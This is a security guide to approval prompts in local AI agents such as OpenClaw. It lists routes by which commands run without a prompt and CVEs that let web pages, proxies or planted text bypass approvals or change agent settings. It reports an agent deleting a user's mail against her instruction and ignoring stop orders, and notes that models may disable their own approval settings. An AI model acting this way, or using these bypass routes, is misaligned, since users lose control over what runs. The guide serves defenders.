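# Securing the approval prompts of local AI agents that run system commands

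## What an approval prompt does in a local agent

A local agent is a program on the user's machine that lets a language model read files, call tools and run system commands. The user asks in ordinary language for a result, such as a tidied folder or a list of overdue invoices, and the model picks the commands that should produce it. Examples include OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can reach through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

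A system command can delete files or send data elsewhere with the user's permissions. Many local agents therefore include an approval prompt, which stops the agent and asks a person to allow or refuse a command. The person entitled to answer is the approver. On a personal machine the approver is normally the user, and much of the difficulty in securing the prompt is telling whether an answer came from the user or from something else that can reach the software.

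### The parts of a local agent

OpenClaw is a convenient example because its maintainers document its internals in some detail. At its centre is the agent's local server, a long-running process called the gateway. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, the gateway listens by default on port 18789 of 127.0.0.1. A port is a number the operating system uses to determine which program should receive an incoming connection. The address 127.0.0.1 is a loopback address, which a machine uses to reach itself, so other computers cannot connect to it directly. Container images are an exception and accept non-loopback connections by default, according to OpenClaw's *Security*.

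The user works through a client, which may be a web interface, a Mac app or a terminal. Each client keeps a WebSocket open to the gateway. This two-way connection lets the gateway push a prompt to the user's screen as soon as it needs an answer. To connect, a client normally presents a token, a long random secret that proves it is allowed to connect. A new client also goes through pairing, a one-time step that registers it as trusted, although direct loopback connections can pair automatically.

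Clients declare a role and a scope when they connect, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol*. Clients in the operator role control the agent, and those in the node role give it abilities, such as using a camera or running commands. Handling approvals requires its own scope, separate from those for reading and writing, so a client can follow a conversation without being able to answer its approval prompts.

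The web interface runs in a browser, and browsers separate sites by origin, which is the combination of a page's scheme, host and port. A page that the gateway serves from port 18789 has a different origin from a news site open in the next tab.

### One command from request to result

Suppose the user types "list the unfinished items in my project" into the web interface. The gateway passes the request to the agent process, which in OpenClaw can run inside the gateway. The agent process sends the model the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model returns a proposed command, `rg -n TODO`, a text search that prints every line containing TODO, with its line number.

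A model's output is text that names a tool and its arguments, and nothing runs until the agent's software turns that text into a process. An approval prompt can let the user accept or reject the command before that happens.

The software now checks its policy. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, OpenClaw keeps settings both in the agent's configuration and on the machine that will run the command, and the stricter of the two applies. The policy may block all commands, run all of them without asking, or run only those that match an allow rule, which is a standing permission to run matching commands without a prompt. In `ask` mode, a command that matches no rule goes to a person. In `auto` mode, it goes first to automated review by a model, and then to a person only if the review doesn't settle it. If an allow rule already covers `rg`, the search runs without a prompt. In this example,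 the mode is `ask` and no rule matches.

When a command is to run on a node, the software prepares a plan with the exact arguments, the working directory and, where it applies, the path of the executable. The gateway stores this plan in an approval record, which describes exactly what the approver is asked to allow, and sends a request to the connected operator clients. The prompt can appear in the web interface or the Mac app. According to OpenClaw's *Approvals*, a user can also list the pending requests with their full text in a terminal and answer one with allow once, allow always or deny. "Allow always" creates an allow rule, which in recent versions covers only the same arguments in the same directory. If no client can show the prompt, the default is to refuse the command.

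The user picks "allow once". The gateway forwards the plan stored in the approval record to the process that runs the command, which on a Mac node is the Mac app. The gateway ignores later edits to the plan and rejects the run if the caller has changed the command, the directory or the session in the meantime. Otherwise, `rg` prints its matching lines, the output goes back to the model, and the model writes the user a summary. If the user had refused, the command would not have run, and the agent would have received notice of the refusal so that it didn't keep waiting.

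Approving a command does not limit what it does once it starts. According to OpenClaw, an approved command can change any files that the host or sandbox permissions allow. This hardly matters for a text search, but it matters a good deal for a build script, because one line on the screen may start hundreds of operations that the approver never sees. A sandbox contains these operations by enforcing limits on the files, network and processes that a command can reach.

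### Telling the model to confirm first

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox it would archive or delete. Her message, which Willison (2026) reproduced along with her account, ended with "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting mail anyway. A screenshot shows her ordering it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. while it kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes there, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, wrote that Yue had lost her entire inbox, but Windows Central reported that she had lost a huge chunk of her mail.

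Yue called it a rookie mistake. The workflow had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but by her account, her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and her instruction was lost. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a long session reaches that limit, the agent's software compresses the earlier part. Her diagnosis does not explain why the stop messages she sent later also had no effect.

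Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, opens with this case and concludes from it that an instruction in natural language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. Yue's sentence was part of the model's input, and it worked only as long as the model had it and followed it. An enforced prompt is code that runs between the model's proposal and the command's execution, so the command still waits for an answer even if compaction removes the whole conversation from the model's input. A reviewer can check whether a product runs a command when the model issues it without asking the user first. If it does, the product has no approval prompt for that command, however reliably the model has asked in the past.

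If OpenClaw's real approval prompt had been on for every command, the first deletion would have waited for Yue's approval, because the screenshot labels the agent's steps as system commands, which the prompt covers. But according to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, commands on the host run without approval prompts by default, which the maintainers call intentional for a single trusted operator. Yue's posts do not include her settings. Even with prompts on, a broad allow rule for her mail program could have let the deletions through along with the searches.

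### Four sources of unwanted commands

The inbox case is an example of a mistaken agent. Nobody attacked Yue, but the software did something she had not asked for. Long tasks make such errors likely. Shyamal Anadkat, a former applied AI engineer at OpenAI, told Goldman that a system that gets 95% of steps right becomes chaotic over a 20-step workflow. If the errors are independent, only about 36% of such workflows finish without one. Approval prompts work best against this kind of error, because the wrong command takes the ordinary path, no one has disguised it, and the approver knows what he or she wanted.

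Prompt injection is text in a page, file or tool result that the model treats as an instruction. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* points out that an agent that accepts messages only from its owner is still exposed, because the text can arrive in an email, a web page or a pasted log. It cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks, which counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those rates are low for a single attempt, but in published tests against state-of-the-art defences, attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded more than 80% of the time. OpenClaw's maintainers conclude that a good model is the easiest layer of protection to add, and that anything with unacceptable consequences also needs enforcement.

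An approval prompt can stop an injected command because it goes through the same check whatever led the model to propose it. An injected command is harder to judge than an honest mistake by the model, though, because the attacker may have chosen one that looks routine, and the model's explanation may repeat the attacker's wording. The approver therefore needs to see the command itself.

An unwanted command can also start from a web page open in the user's browser. Because the browser runs on the same machine as the gateway, a page from an outside site may be able to make the browser connect to a loopback address. If the gateway accepts that connection as an operator's, the page gains the rights of the user's own interface. It can send requests to the agent and, if its scope includes approvals, answer the resulting prompts. The prompts then offer no protection, so the page has to be kept out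 earlier by a check on the connection's token or origin. A prompt helps only when a page can submit requests but can neither answer prompts nor change the policy.

Finally, any other program on the machine can open a loopback connection as easily as a browser can. If the program runs under a different user account, a token in a file that only the owner can read will normally keep it from connecting as an operator. If it runs under the same account, a prompt can do very little against it.

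### Malware under the user's own account

Desktop operating systems grant most rights to accounts, and a program that the user starts, knowingly or not, inherits them. It can generally read and change the user's files, including the agent's secrets and settings. OpenClaw describes a file in a folder of the user's home directory that holds both the approval settings and the token for the local socket that carries approvals. Newer versions keep the settings in a database under the same folder. Malware that can read the folder can pose as a legitimate client, and if it can write there, it can loosen the policy so that no prompt appears.

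OpenClaw's maintainers accept this limit in their published trust model, which treats anyone who can modify the folder as a trusted operator and describes approvals as guardrails for the operator's intent. For strong boundaries, they recommend sandboxing and separate hosts or accounts.

Hiding the token better would add little protection, because malware under the user's account can already run commands with the user's rights. It can delete the same mail or copy the same files without going through the agent, so no prompt will appear.

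A prompt can stop such malware only if the account can neither answer the prompt nor interfere with the command's execution, for instance when the command runs on a second machine and the approver answers on a device that the malware does not control. OpenClaw's nodes provide part of this separation. A node on another machine enforces its own approval settings, and a strict setting there still applies when the gateway's setting is looser. But OpenClaw also treats a caller authenticated to the gateway as a trusted operator for the paired nodes, so malware with the user's credentials on the gateway machine may still be able to answer the prompt.

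### When a yes means something

An approval protects the user against the other sources if the right person answered the prompt, saw what would run, and judged it.

The right person has answered a prompt if the approval came from the approver, not from a web page, another program or the agent itself. This is harder to establish in a shared chat. OpenClaw describes everyone who can message an agent with tools as sharing the authority its owner has given it, so being able to message the agent is poor evidence that someone may approve its commands.

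A user needs more than the text of a command to know what would run. `rg -n TODO` is harmless if `rg` is the search program the user installed, but the prompt could look identical if `rg` were a different program with the same name in a temporary folder. The working directory also matters, because the same search can run over a project or a folder of private letters. The prompt has to show enough to distinguish these cases, and the command that runs has to be the one it showed.

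Judgement is the condition that software can do least to guarantee. The right person can approve an accurate prompt from habit, or without understanding the consequence. In Yan's experiment with people who had no professional software background, participants who had to approve every action still allowed about 40% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. The record of such an approval correctly shows who approved which command, and a stronger token or a more exact record would not have prevented it.

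## Finding every way a command can run without a prompt

An approval prompt covers only the commands that reach it, and a local agent can have several ways to run a command. A reviewer needs to list them before evaluating the prompt itself. The list starts with the ports the agent's software listens on, followed by the endpoints (addresses or named methods that other programs can call) that start processes. It then covers the endpoints and files that can change the approval policy, the overrides that apply to a single session, and what happens when nobody is there to answer the prompt.

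For each route, the list should name the program that runs the command, the credential a caller needs and the policy that determines whether a prompt appears. The reviewer can then send a harmless command through the route, such as one that prints the date, and check whether it triggers one. Reading the documentation is not enough, because defaults change between versions and a manual can contradict itself.

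### Listening ports

Commands such as `ss -ltnp` on Linux or `lsof -nP -iTCP -sTCP:LISTEN` on a Mac list open ports and the programs that own them. Comparing a list taken while the agent runs with one taken after it quits shows which ports belong to it. Optional features should be on during the first listing, since some open their own ports. A port on 0.0.0.0 accepts connections on every IPv4 network interface, but the inventory should include loopback ports too.

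A list of ports misses two parts of OpenClaw, its approval socket and its nodes. By default, OpenClaw carries approvals over a local socket that is a file in the user's home directory and has no port number. According to OpenClaw's *Node pairing*, a node opens its own connection to the gateway, so a machine can take commands from the gateway without listening on any port. The command `openclaw nodes status` shows the paired nodes and what each can do.

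### Endpoints that start processes

An endpoint's name doesn't reliably show what it can start. If the source code is available, a safer method is to find each place where the software launches a process and trace the callers back to whatever a user, a model or another program can reach.

In OpenClaw, the model can run a command by calling the `exec` tool, and `system.run` runs commands on a node. The HTTP endpoint `/tools/invoke` also lets callers use tools directly. At that endpoint, OpenClaw gives any caller that presents the gateway's shared token the full default set of operator scopes, even if the caller declared fewer, so a script meant to have narrow rights may have broad ones.

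OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* adds scheduled jobs and plugins. Scheduled jobs keep running after the chat that created them ends. Plugins run inside the gateway's process, so the maintainers advise treating them as trusted code, and even installing or updating one executes code. OpenClaw can also run other coding agents through a plugin called ACPX. According to OpenClaw's *Permission modes*, ACPX has its own permission settings, one of which approves all writes and shell commands. ACPX's settings don't loosen OpenClaw's, or vice versa. Checking only the `exec` policy therefore doesn't cover those agents.

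Blocking a tool by name does not always block the actions it performs. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* points out that denying the `write` tool while allowing `exec` does not make shell commands read-only. The gateway's list of forbidden node commands has a similar limit because it matches names such as `system.run` without examining the shell text inside a request.

### How OpenClaw decides whether to ask

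Two settings determine what happens to a command on the gateway machine or a node. `security` sets which commands may run: `deny` blocks all of them, `allowlist` permits those that match an allow rule, and `full` permits commands whether or not they match. `ask` sets when a prompt appears: `off` means never, `on-miss` means only when no allow rule matches, and `always` means for every command.

| `security` / `ask` | Command that matches an allow rule | Command that matches none |
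|---|---|---|
| `deny` / `off` | Blocked | Blocked |
| `allowlist` / `off` | Runs without a prompt | Blocked without a prompt |
| `allowlist` / `on-miss` | Runs without a prompt | Prompts |
| `full` / `off` | Runs without a prompt | Runs without a prompt |

The effect of `ask` depends on the value it is paired with. Setting it to `off` is part of the strictest policy in the table when paired with `deny`, but the loosest when paired with `full`. When `ask` is `always`, even a listed command triggers a prompt, including one the user previously chose to "allow always". The `strictInlineEval` setting, which is off by default, adds an optional exception to the last row. It can require approval for code passed directly on the command line even under `full` and `off`.

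OpenClaw applies the stricter of the agent's configuration and the settings on the machine that runs the command. If the configuration sets `full` with `ask` off but the machine's settings are `allowlist` with `on-miss`, an unlisted command triggers a prompt. Where the machine's settings omit a field, the configuration's value applies. Under ordinary configuration, a command can therefore run without a prompt only if both layers allow it, and tightening either one closes that route. The command `openclaw approvals get` prints the requested policy, the machine's policy and the effective result. It has to be run for the gateway and for each node.

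A strict policy also does not carry over from one installation to another. OpenClaw can keep its data in a non-default state directory, but it never imports approval settings from the default directory into the new one.

By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the gateway and on nodes without a prompt. The current edition of its *Exec approvals* gives the defaults for both as `security` at `full` and `ask` off. Only a sandbox defaults to `deny`. The June 2026 edition contains a sample settings file with `security` at `deny`, which a reader could mistake for the default, and the current edition keeps much the same sample. *Node pairing* also gives `full` with `ask` off as the local default, and warns users who find this too broad to configure approvals before they enrol a machine with a setup link. An administrator's setup link can approve a new node and its ability to run commands in one step,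 so the node may run commands without a prompt from the start.

Defaults also differ between distributions. Kilo's *Exec Approvals* gives `deny` and `on-miss` as the defaults for KiloClaw. So only the effective policy on the machine is worth recording in the inventory.

### Endpoints and files that change the policy

An agent's settings need as much protection as its approval prompt, as a 2026 flaw in the machine-learning platform MLflow shows. Version 3.9.0 included an Assistant that ran on the user's machine and used Claude Code as a sub-agent. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-2611 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's catalogue of software flaws, the Assistant's endpoints did not properly check where requests came from. An outside web page could bypass the restriction to loopback (connections from the same machine), change the Assistant's configuration to full access, and have Claude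 Code run arbitrary commands.

Crosley (2026), in *Loopback Is Not a Trust Boundary*, examined MLflow's source and found that turning on its full-access setting, which was off by default, made MLflow start Claude Code in a mode that suppresses permission prompts. The attacker did not need to defeat Claude Code's prompt, because a setting in another program could turn it off.

MLflow had included protection against hostile web requests since version 3.5.0, but it did not cover the Assistant's endpoints. Crosley traced the failure to the function that decided which paths should receive the origin check. It recognised one path prefix, the Assistant's endpoints used another, and nobody had updated the function. The developers had in effect assumed that every endpoint needing protection would use the old prefix. A second part of the server accepted requests from any origin. The developers extended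 the check to the Assistant's prefix and limited the accepted origins to a configured list and localhost addresses.

NVD lists 3.10.0 as the version that fixes the flaw. Crosley dates that release to 20 February 2026, about three months before NVD published the record on 19 May. Snyk's *Origin Validation Error Affecting mlflow package* (2026) instead recommends upgrading to 3.11.0rc1 or higher. Crosley's account of the code change supports the CVE record, but upgrading to 3.11.0 or later satisfies both. OSV's *CVE-2026-2611* lists a critical severity score of 9.6 out of 10, while Snyk rates the flaw medium.

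Crosley proposes a test of about 20 lines that checks every endpoint the server has registered and fails if any is outside the protected set. The same test suits any local agent and is worth running on each build, because the dangerous endpoint is likely to be the most recently added one.

A policy change can let every later command run without a prompt, so it must require at least as much authority as approving a single command. If the settings endpoint accepts a weaker credential than the approval endpoint, anyone with the weaker credential can bypass approval by changing the policy.

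OpenClaw follows this rule for nodes. Approving a node's request to let its approval settings be read or changed takes the pairing and administrator scopes, the same as approving its request to run commands. According to OpenClaw's *Session permission modes*, only an administrator can give a session full access. Judging by the documented scopes, the rule for switching a session from "Ask me" to "Auto-review" looks too loose, because it requires only the write scope, while answering approvals requires a separate one. A client that cannot answer a prompt may therefore be able to send the decision to automated review, which can allow a low- or medium-risk command without asking a person.

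### Keeping the agent out of its own settings

An agent that can edit its approval settings can turn off the prompt and then run the command. Even a model that isn't hostile may do this after a refusal, if it treats the setting as an obstacle to its task. Prompt injection can also cause a model to do this. If the product restricts file edits less than commands, the approver may not notice the edit or the command that follows.

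GitHub Copilot had a flaw of this kind in 2025. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773*, Copilot could modify project files without the user's approval, including the file where Visual Studio Code keeps a project's settings. Text planted in source code could therefore lead to code running on the user's machine. Microsoft rated the flaw 7.8 out of 10. The project folder held settings for the tools working on it, so it was wrong to assume that a change there affected only the user's work.

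The fix for such a flaw is to separate settings files from ordinary project files, so that a general permission to edit does not cover them. Visual Studio Code has what Microsoft calls "sensitive file protections", and Microsoft's record for a later flaw, CVE-2025-62453, concerns a way to bypass them. That November, Microsoft (2025) fixed another security bypass in the Copilot Chat extension, CVE-2025-62449, in version 0.32.5. A list of protected files evidently needs its own tests, including some that use alternative names and links for the same file.

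According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code never automatically approves writes to protected paths, except in the mode that bypasses permissions and in planning sessions where that mode is available.

OpenClaw does not let the agent's `gateway` tool write configuration. To make a lasting change, the agent has to request it through another tool. In a restricted session, a person must approve the exact change, and a free-text "yes" in the chat does not count. In a session with full access, including one whose default settings amount to full access, permitted changes go through without a prompt. Setting `tools.openclaw.autoApproveChanges` to `false` makes these changes require a person's approval. Even with full access, the agent cannot widen this permission by itself. An administrator has to do it, or a person has to approve the exact change.

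An agent whose shell commands already run unprompted may also be able to change the approval settings without using either tool, because OpenClaw has a command that replaces the approval policy from a file. File tools need checking as well, and OpenClaw's pages conflict on the default for `apply_patch`. *Session permission modes* says the tool can write outside the workspace, while *Tool and agent permissions* says it is confined to the workspace. A user who wants it confined should set `tools.exec.applyPatch.workspaceOnly` to `true` explicitly.

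Keeping the settings where the agent's commands cannot reach them is better still. A sandbox can do this if it does not expose the state directory. A separate account that owns the settings can also do this, as long as the agent's account has no credential for changing them.

### Session overrides

OpenClaw normally applies the stricter of its two layers of settings, but a session explicitly given full access is an exception. A reviewer can therefore find strict settings in both layers and still miss a session that runs commands without a prompt. For example, if the gateway machine is set to `allowlist` with `ask` at `always` and an administrator gives one session full access, that session's commands run on the gateway without a prompt. Tightening the session's `security` setting later makes the machine's settings apply again, but tightening only `ask` does not.

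A chat directive can also override approval settings temporarily. In the June documentation, `/exec security=full ask=off` applied to the whole current session. In current versions, OpenClaw applies it only to the message that contains it, and the session's own mode and the machine's policy can still restrict it. Another directive, `/elevated full`, skips approvals only when both layers already resolve to `full` with `ask` off.

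Changing the default for new sessions does not affect existing ones, so the inventory has to include every open session. Switching to a stricter mode during a task cancels pending approvals, but commands that have already started keep running.

### When nobody can answer

A prompt may go unanswered because the laptop is asleep, the app has closed or the user is away. The agent's software then has to run or refuse the command, and refusing is the safe choice. OpenClaw's `askFallback` setting controls what happens when no approval interface is reachable or a prompt times out. It defaults to `deny`. With `allowlist`, the command runs only if it matches an allow rule.

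The third value, `full`, has changed meaning. In the June documentation it allowed the command. In the current version it adds no restriction, so an allowlist policy still blocks unlisted commands. The combination to look for is `security` at `full`, `ask` at `always` and `askFallback` at `full`. With these settings, the user sees a prompt for every command and can reasonably think the machine is well guarded, but ordinary commands still run when nobody answers. Disconnecting every client and sending a harmless command will expose this.

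Scheduled jobs need the same test because they often run while nobody is watching. When a job on the gateway needs approval, OpenClaw contacts only connected apps and clients that can show the request, and refuses at once if there are none. If the approver picks "always allow", the same job can repeat that exact command without a prompt. By default, this permission lasts until someone revokes it. `openclaw approvals grants list` shows these standing permissions and how often each has been used. A job on a node never shows a prompt, so its outcome depends on the node's own policy.

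A command could also run without a prompt if the approval system fails. When the Mac app cannot reach the database that holds its policy, it refuses to run the command. A reviewer of another product can stop its policy service in a test installation and check whether it also refuses.

### Signs of an unprompted route

The surest sign that commands can run without approval is a harmless test command that produces output with no prompt while `ask` is set to `always`. Other signs appear in the settings and logs. OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* describes the `openclaw security audit` command, which checks for several of them. The command's `--fix` option tightens file permissions and open group-chat policies but does not turn on approval prompts.

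- The effective policy on the gateway or any node is `full` with `ask` off. The audit reports `security` at `full` as a warning about the general setup.
- A session has full access although the machine's approval settings are strict.
- `askFallback` has any value other than `deny`.
- An allow rule covers an interpreter such as Python while `strictInlineEval` is off, so one rule may cover almost any program.
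- `autoAllowSkills` is on. On nodes, it treats programs named by installed skills, which are add-on instructions for the agent, as though the user had listed them.
- Sandbox settings exist but sandbox mode is off. Commands that the user expects to run in the sandbox may then run on the gateway machine.
- An allow rule's last-used time, or the use count of a scheduled job's standing permission, shows activity that the user can't account for.
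- The approval settings changed when no administrator was editing them.
- The audit reports active suppressions. OpenClaw normally requires approval before an agent's shell command can add or remove one, but not when commands already run with `full` and `ask` off. The hidden findings remain in the audit's JSON output under `suppressedFindings`.

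## Authenticating connections from the same machine

A client that connects to a local agent's server as an operator may be able to answer the agent's approval prompts. The server therefore has to verify who is connecting before it accepts an answer as the approver's. OpenClaw's developers, like MLflow's, relied partly on the caller's address for this. Connections from a loopback address skipped checks that connections from other computers had to pass, which led to several serious flaws.

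### Why developers trust loopback

Luz (2026), who leads research at the security company Oasis Security, points out in *OpenClaw Vulnerability* that OpenClaw's command-line client, Mac app and web dashboard all connect from the user's own machine. Other computers can't connect to a server that listens only on loopback, so the remaining callers look like the user's own programs. Extra checks then seem to inconvenience the user without keeping anyone out.

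OpenClaw's gateway uses throttling to limit how often a caller may present a wrong password or token. *feat(gateway): add auth rate-limiting & brute-force protection (#15035)*, by the contributor buerbaumer and OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, added the throttling and exempted loopback addresses by default so that a few failed attempts could never lock the owner out of a command-line session.

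A loopback address shows that some process on the same machine opened the connection. The operating system supplies the address, and another computer cannot normally forge it. But the address does not show which process connected, whose account it runs under, or who caused it to connect. For example, a web page can cause a local browser to open a loopback connection, and a local proxy can open one to forward a request from a stranger on the internet.

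### The OpenClaw flaw of February 2026

In February 2026 Luz and his colleagues reported that a web page could take over an OpenClaw agent with a password-protected gateway. The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), attributes this to three behaviours that a page could combine.

The gateway checked the origin of connections from its own web interface but not from some other types of client. Clients declare their own type, so whether the gateway checked a connection's origin depended on what the caller claimed to be. The gateway also exempted loopback connections from password throttling, and Luz found that it did not log their failed attempts. Once a caller had the right password, the gateway could pair the caller's device as a new one without asking the user, because the connection was local.

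Each exemption made sense for software the user had chosen to run, but browsers also let outside pages open WebSockets to loopback addresses. A page could therefore guess passwords at full speed and then register itself as a trusted device. In Luz's demonstration, the page gained administrator permissions, which let it send the agent messages, read the gateway's configuration and logs, and list the paired nodes. It could presumably also have answered approval prompts, or changed the policy so that none appeared.

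The maintainers call the flaw "serious, but conditional". Their advisory lists four conditions, all of which had to hold:

- The gateway was reachable on loopback, which is the default.
- It used a password for authentication.
- The user opened web content that the attacker controlled.
- The password was weak enough to guess in a feasible number of attempts.

The maintainers' version is more accurate than Oasis's announcement, because Luz's own scenario includes a password and a visit to the page. The announcement described a takeover by any website with no user interaction. But the first condition held by default and one careless click was enough to meet the third, so anyone using a password had little protection beyond its strength.

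The severity scores are based on different assumptions about where an attack comes from. OSV lists two scores on CVSS, a standard severity scale: 7.5 (high) under version 3 and 5.7 (medium) under version 4. The medium score is for a local attacker who already has some access and needs nothing from the user. NVD's *CVE-2026-32025* lists a version 4 score of 7.5 from the security company VulnCheck, for a network attacker who has no access and needs the user to do something. VulnCheck's description fits the advisory better. The medium score seems to be based on the same mistake that caused the flaw, which is to take a local connection as evidence of a local attacker.

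According to Luz, the maintainers shipped a fix within 24 hours. Version 2026.2.25 changed all three behaviours:

- The gateway checks the origin of direct WebSocket connections from browsers, including those that do not identify themselves as the web interface or web chat.
- It throttles failed attempts from browsers even when they arrive over loopback.
- It no longer silently pairs browser clients other than its own web interface.

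After these repairs, the gateway no longer trusts most loopback connections from browsers, but it still trusts those from other local programs.

### How long a password or token lasts

Luz reports "hundreds" of guesses a second from a browser but gives no exact rate. The table shows search times at an assumed 300 guesses a second and at a limit of ten a minute. These are the times to try every possibility, so an average search would take about half as long.

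| Secret | 300 guesses a second (assumed) | 10 guesses a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Password on a list of 10,000 | 33 seconds | Nearly 17 hours |
| Random 128-bit token | About 4 × 10²⁸ years | About 6 × 10³¹ years |

Without throttling, an attacker can try every password on the list during one short visit to a page. If guesses are limited to ten a minute, the page would have to stay open for most of a day. Throttling does much less to protect the most common passwords, because attackers try those first and can still guess any of the top hundred within ten minutes.

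OpenClaw's *Rate limiting* gives the current default as a five-minute lockout after ten failures in 60 seconds. A caller that keeps triggering the lockout gets about ten guesses every five minutes and needs around three and a half days to try the same list. A caller that stays just under the limit is never locked out, so 17 hours is the safer figure to plan with.

A 128-bit token has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is too many for an attacker to search at either rate. An OpenClaw installation with such a token had the same three weaknesses in February, but a page could not practically exploit them by guessing. The token has to be random, because a memorable phrase can be longer and still appear on an attacker's list.

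### When a proxy makes remote traffic look local

A reverse proxy accepts requests from outside and passes them to a server behind it. People use one to reach an agent at home from a phone or from work. If the proxy runs on the same machine as the gateway, it opens its own connection to the gateway, typically over loopback. Every visitor's requests then reach the gateway with the source address 127.0.0.1.

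Proxies usually put the visitor's address in a header, a line of text attached to the request, such as `X-Forwarded-For`. Any client can write this header, so a server should trust it only from proxies the administrator has listed. In OpenClaw, administrators list them in `gateway.trustedProxies`. In early versions, if this setting was empty behind a proxy, the gateway treated every outside connection as local, which could bypass authentication and pair devices automatically. orlyjamie and Steinberger fixed this in early 2026 in *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy (#1795)*. After the fix, the gateway no longer treated a connection as local if it carried a proxy header from an unlisted address, and refused such a connection if authentication was off. When an unlisted proxy on the same machine forwards a request to a route that uses the gateway's authentication,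 OpenClaw now rejects the request before checking any credential.

The early repair changed the gateway's WebSocket handling, but other code still treated loopback requests, which come from the same machine, as authenticated. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) describes this flaw in the webhook handler for BlueBubbles, a bridge to Apple's iMessage. A webhook is an address where another service delivers events. Because the handler accepted every loopback request, anyone who could reach a proxy in front of it could insert messages without the webhook's password. Version 2026.2.12 fixed the flaw.

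Even with the proxy listed, OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.22 could accept forged forwarding headers that made a remote caller look like a loopback client, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-35656* (2026). The caller could then bypass throttling and the login for the canvas, where the gateway serves pages written by the agent. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, the gateway reads the chain of addresses from the end nearest to it, skips loopback addresses and known proxies, and uses the first address that remains. The proxy also has to overwrite or safely rebuild any forwarding header the visitor sent.

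Another flaw, CVE-2026-53817, affected pairing on gateways open to the local network and on web interfaces that people reached with a shared token. According to the maintainers' advisory, which Corgea's *OpenClaw* reproduces, a caller could misrepresent where it was connecting from while pairing with the web interface and obtain a device token with administrator rights. The gateway had treated signs that a connection was local as enough to decide on pairing. The caller already needed enough network access or authentication to reach the pairing step, so the flaw did not expose gateways to unauthenticated strangers on the internet.

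The flaw could, however, turn temporary access into permanent access. Suppose a user lends a colleague the shared token for an afternoon and replaces it that evening. A device token obtained in the meantime would still work, because replacing the shared token does not remove paired devices. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53817* (2026) rates the flaw 8.0 and OSV's *CVE-2026-53817* (2026) rates it 8.7, both high. Version 2026.5.22 fixed it. Anyone who ran an affected configuration should also remove any paired devices they don't recognise, since there is no reason to expect the upgrade to remove devices paired earlier.

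Some forwarding programs add no header to the traffic they pass along. The gateway cannot distinguish these connections from ones opened by a local program, and OpenClaw advises against relying on such forwarders to secure remote access. OpenClaw uses a separate loopback listener for Tailscale, a private-network service that it can manage itself, so the gateway can identify Tailscale traffic by the listener it arrives on. Other developers could copy this design, because it does not depend on a header that the caller might control.

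### What OpenClaw still approves for local connections

OpenClaw still gives direct loopback connections special treatment, but they normally have to authenticate first. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the gateway requires authentication by default, and the setup process generates a token even for loopback use. By default, OpenClaw then approves the following for trusted local connections without asking anyone:

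- the first pairing of a new device
- a change of role or an increase in scope for a device that has already paired
- the first set of abilities declared by a local node that paired silently, unless it is a browser
- routine changes to a device's details, such as a new operating-system version.

The increase in scope matters most for approval prompts, because a local client that lacks the scope to answer them can apparently gain it without anyone's consent. Keeping that scope separate therefore offers little protection on loopback against a program that already has the shared token.

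A node still needs approval to add abilities later, as does a node whose token the owner has revoked. A connection with a forwarding header no longer counts as local. Clients on the local network or on Tailscale also need approval, even if they run on the gateway's machine and connect through its Tailscale address.

OpenClaw's *Network* explains that the automatic approvals are meant to keep use on the same machine smooth. For example, a client that runs in a temporary container creates a new device identity on every run, so it would otherwise need a person's consent each time. OpenClaw also argues that the approvals do little to weaken security. It counts a connection forwarded through SSH, the standard tool for remote logins, as local because someone with ordinary SSH access can already read the gateway's token.

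This argument is sound for a laptop with one user, but weaker where someone can reach the loopback port but cannot read the owner's files. Two such cases, according to OpenClaw, are a Mac with several users and SSH keys that allow port forwarding but no shell. If such a caller obtains the shared token some other way, pairing is the remaining check, and automatic approval removes it. Setting `gateway.nodes.pairing.autoApproveLocal` to `false` requires a person to approve new devices, role changes, scope increases and a node's first abilities. Turning automatic approval back on can let a node gain abilities that a person earlier refused, so it should stay off once disabled.

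### Random tokens

The agent's software should generate the token, because passwords that people choose tend to be guessable. A token made at installation is more convenient, since each client has to fetch it only once. A token made at each launch limits how long a leaked copy works, but every client has to fetch the new one after a restart. This limit helps a good deal when an agent starts afresh for each task, but very little when a gateway runs for months.

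OpenClaw suggests generating a token with `openssl rand -hex 32`, which produces 256 random bits written as 64 characters. The gateway refuses to start with a blank token, the literal words `undefined` or `null`, or a placeholder from published examples. Faulty scripts and copied settings files tend to leave these values behind. The audit also warns about secrets shorter than 24 characters, but a longer secret that is easy to guess, such as a line from a well-known song, would pass that check.

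To check a client's token, the server needs the token itself or something derived from it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, supports both for its WebSocket server. According to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the server can read the token from a file or take only its SHA-256 hash. Nobody can feasibly recover a random token from its hash, so with this option a leaked copy of the server's settings doesn't let anyone connect. But authentication is optional, and servers listening beyond loopback currently accept unauthenticated connections by default.

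A strong token also protects nothing if the server does not check it properly. OSV's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw before version 2026.2.2, in which the gateway skipped its device identity check if a token was present, without first validating it. Some local routes had no token check. OpenClaw's notes for version 2026.2.12 list a new authentication requirement for the loopback routes that control a browser.

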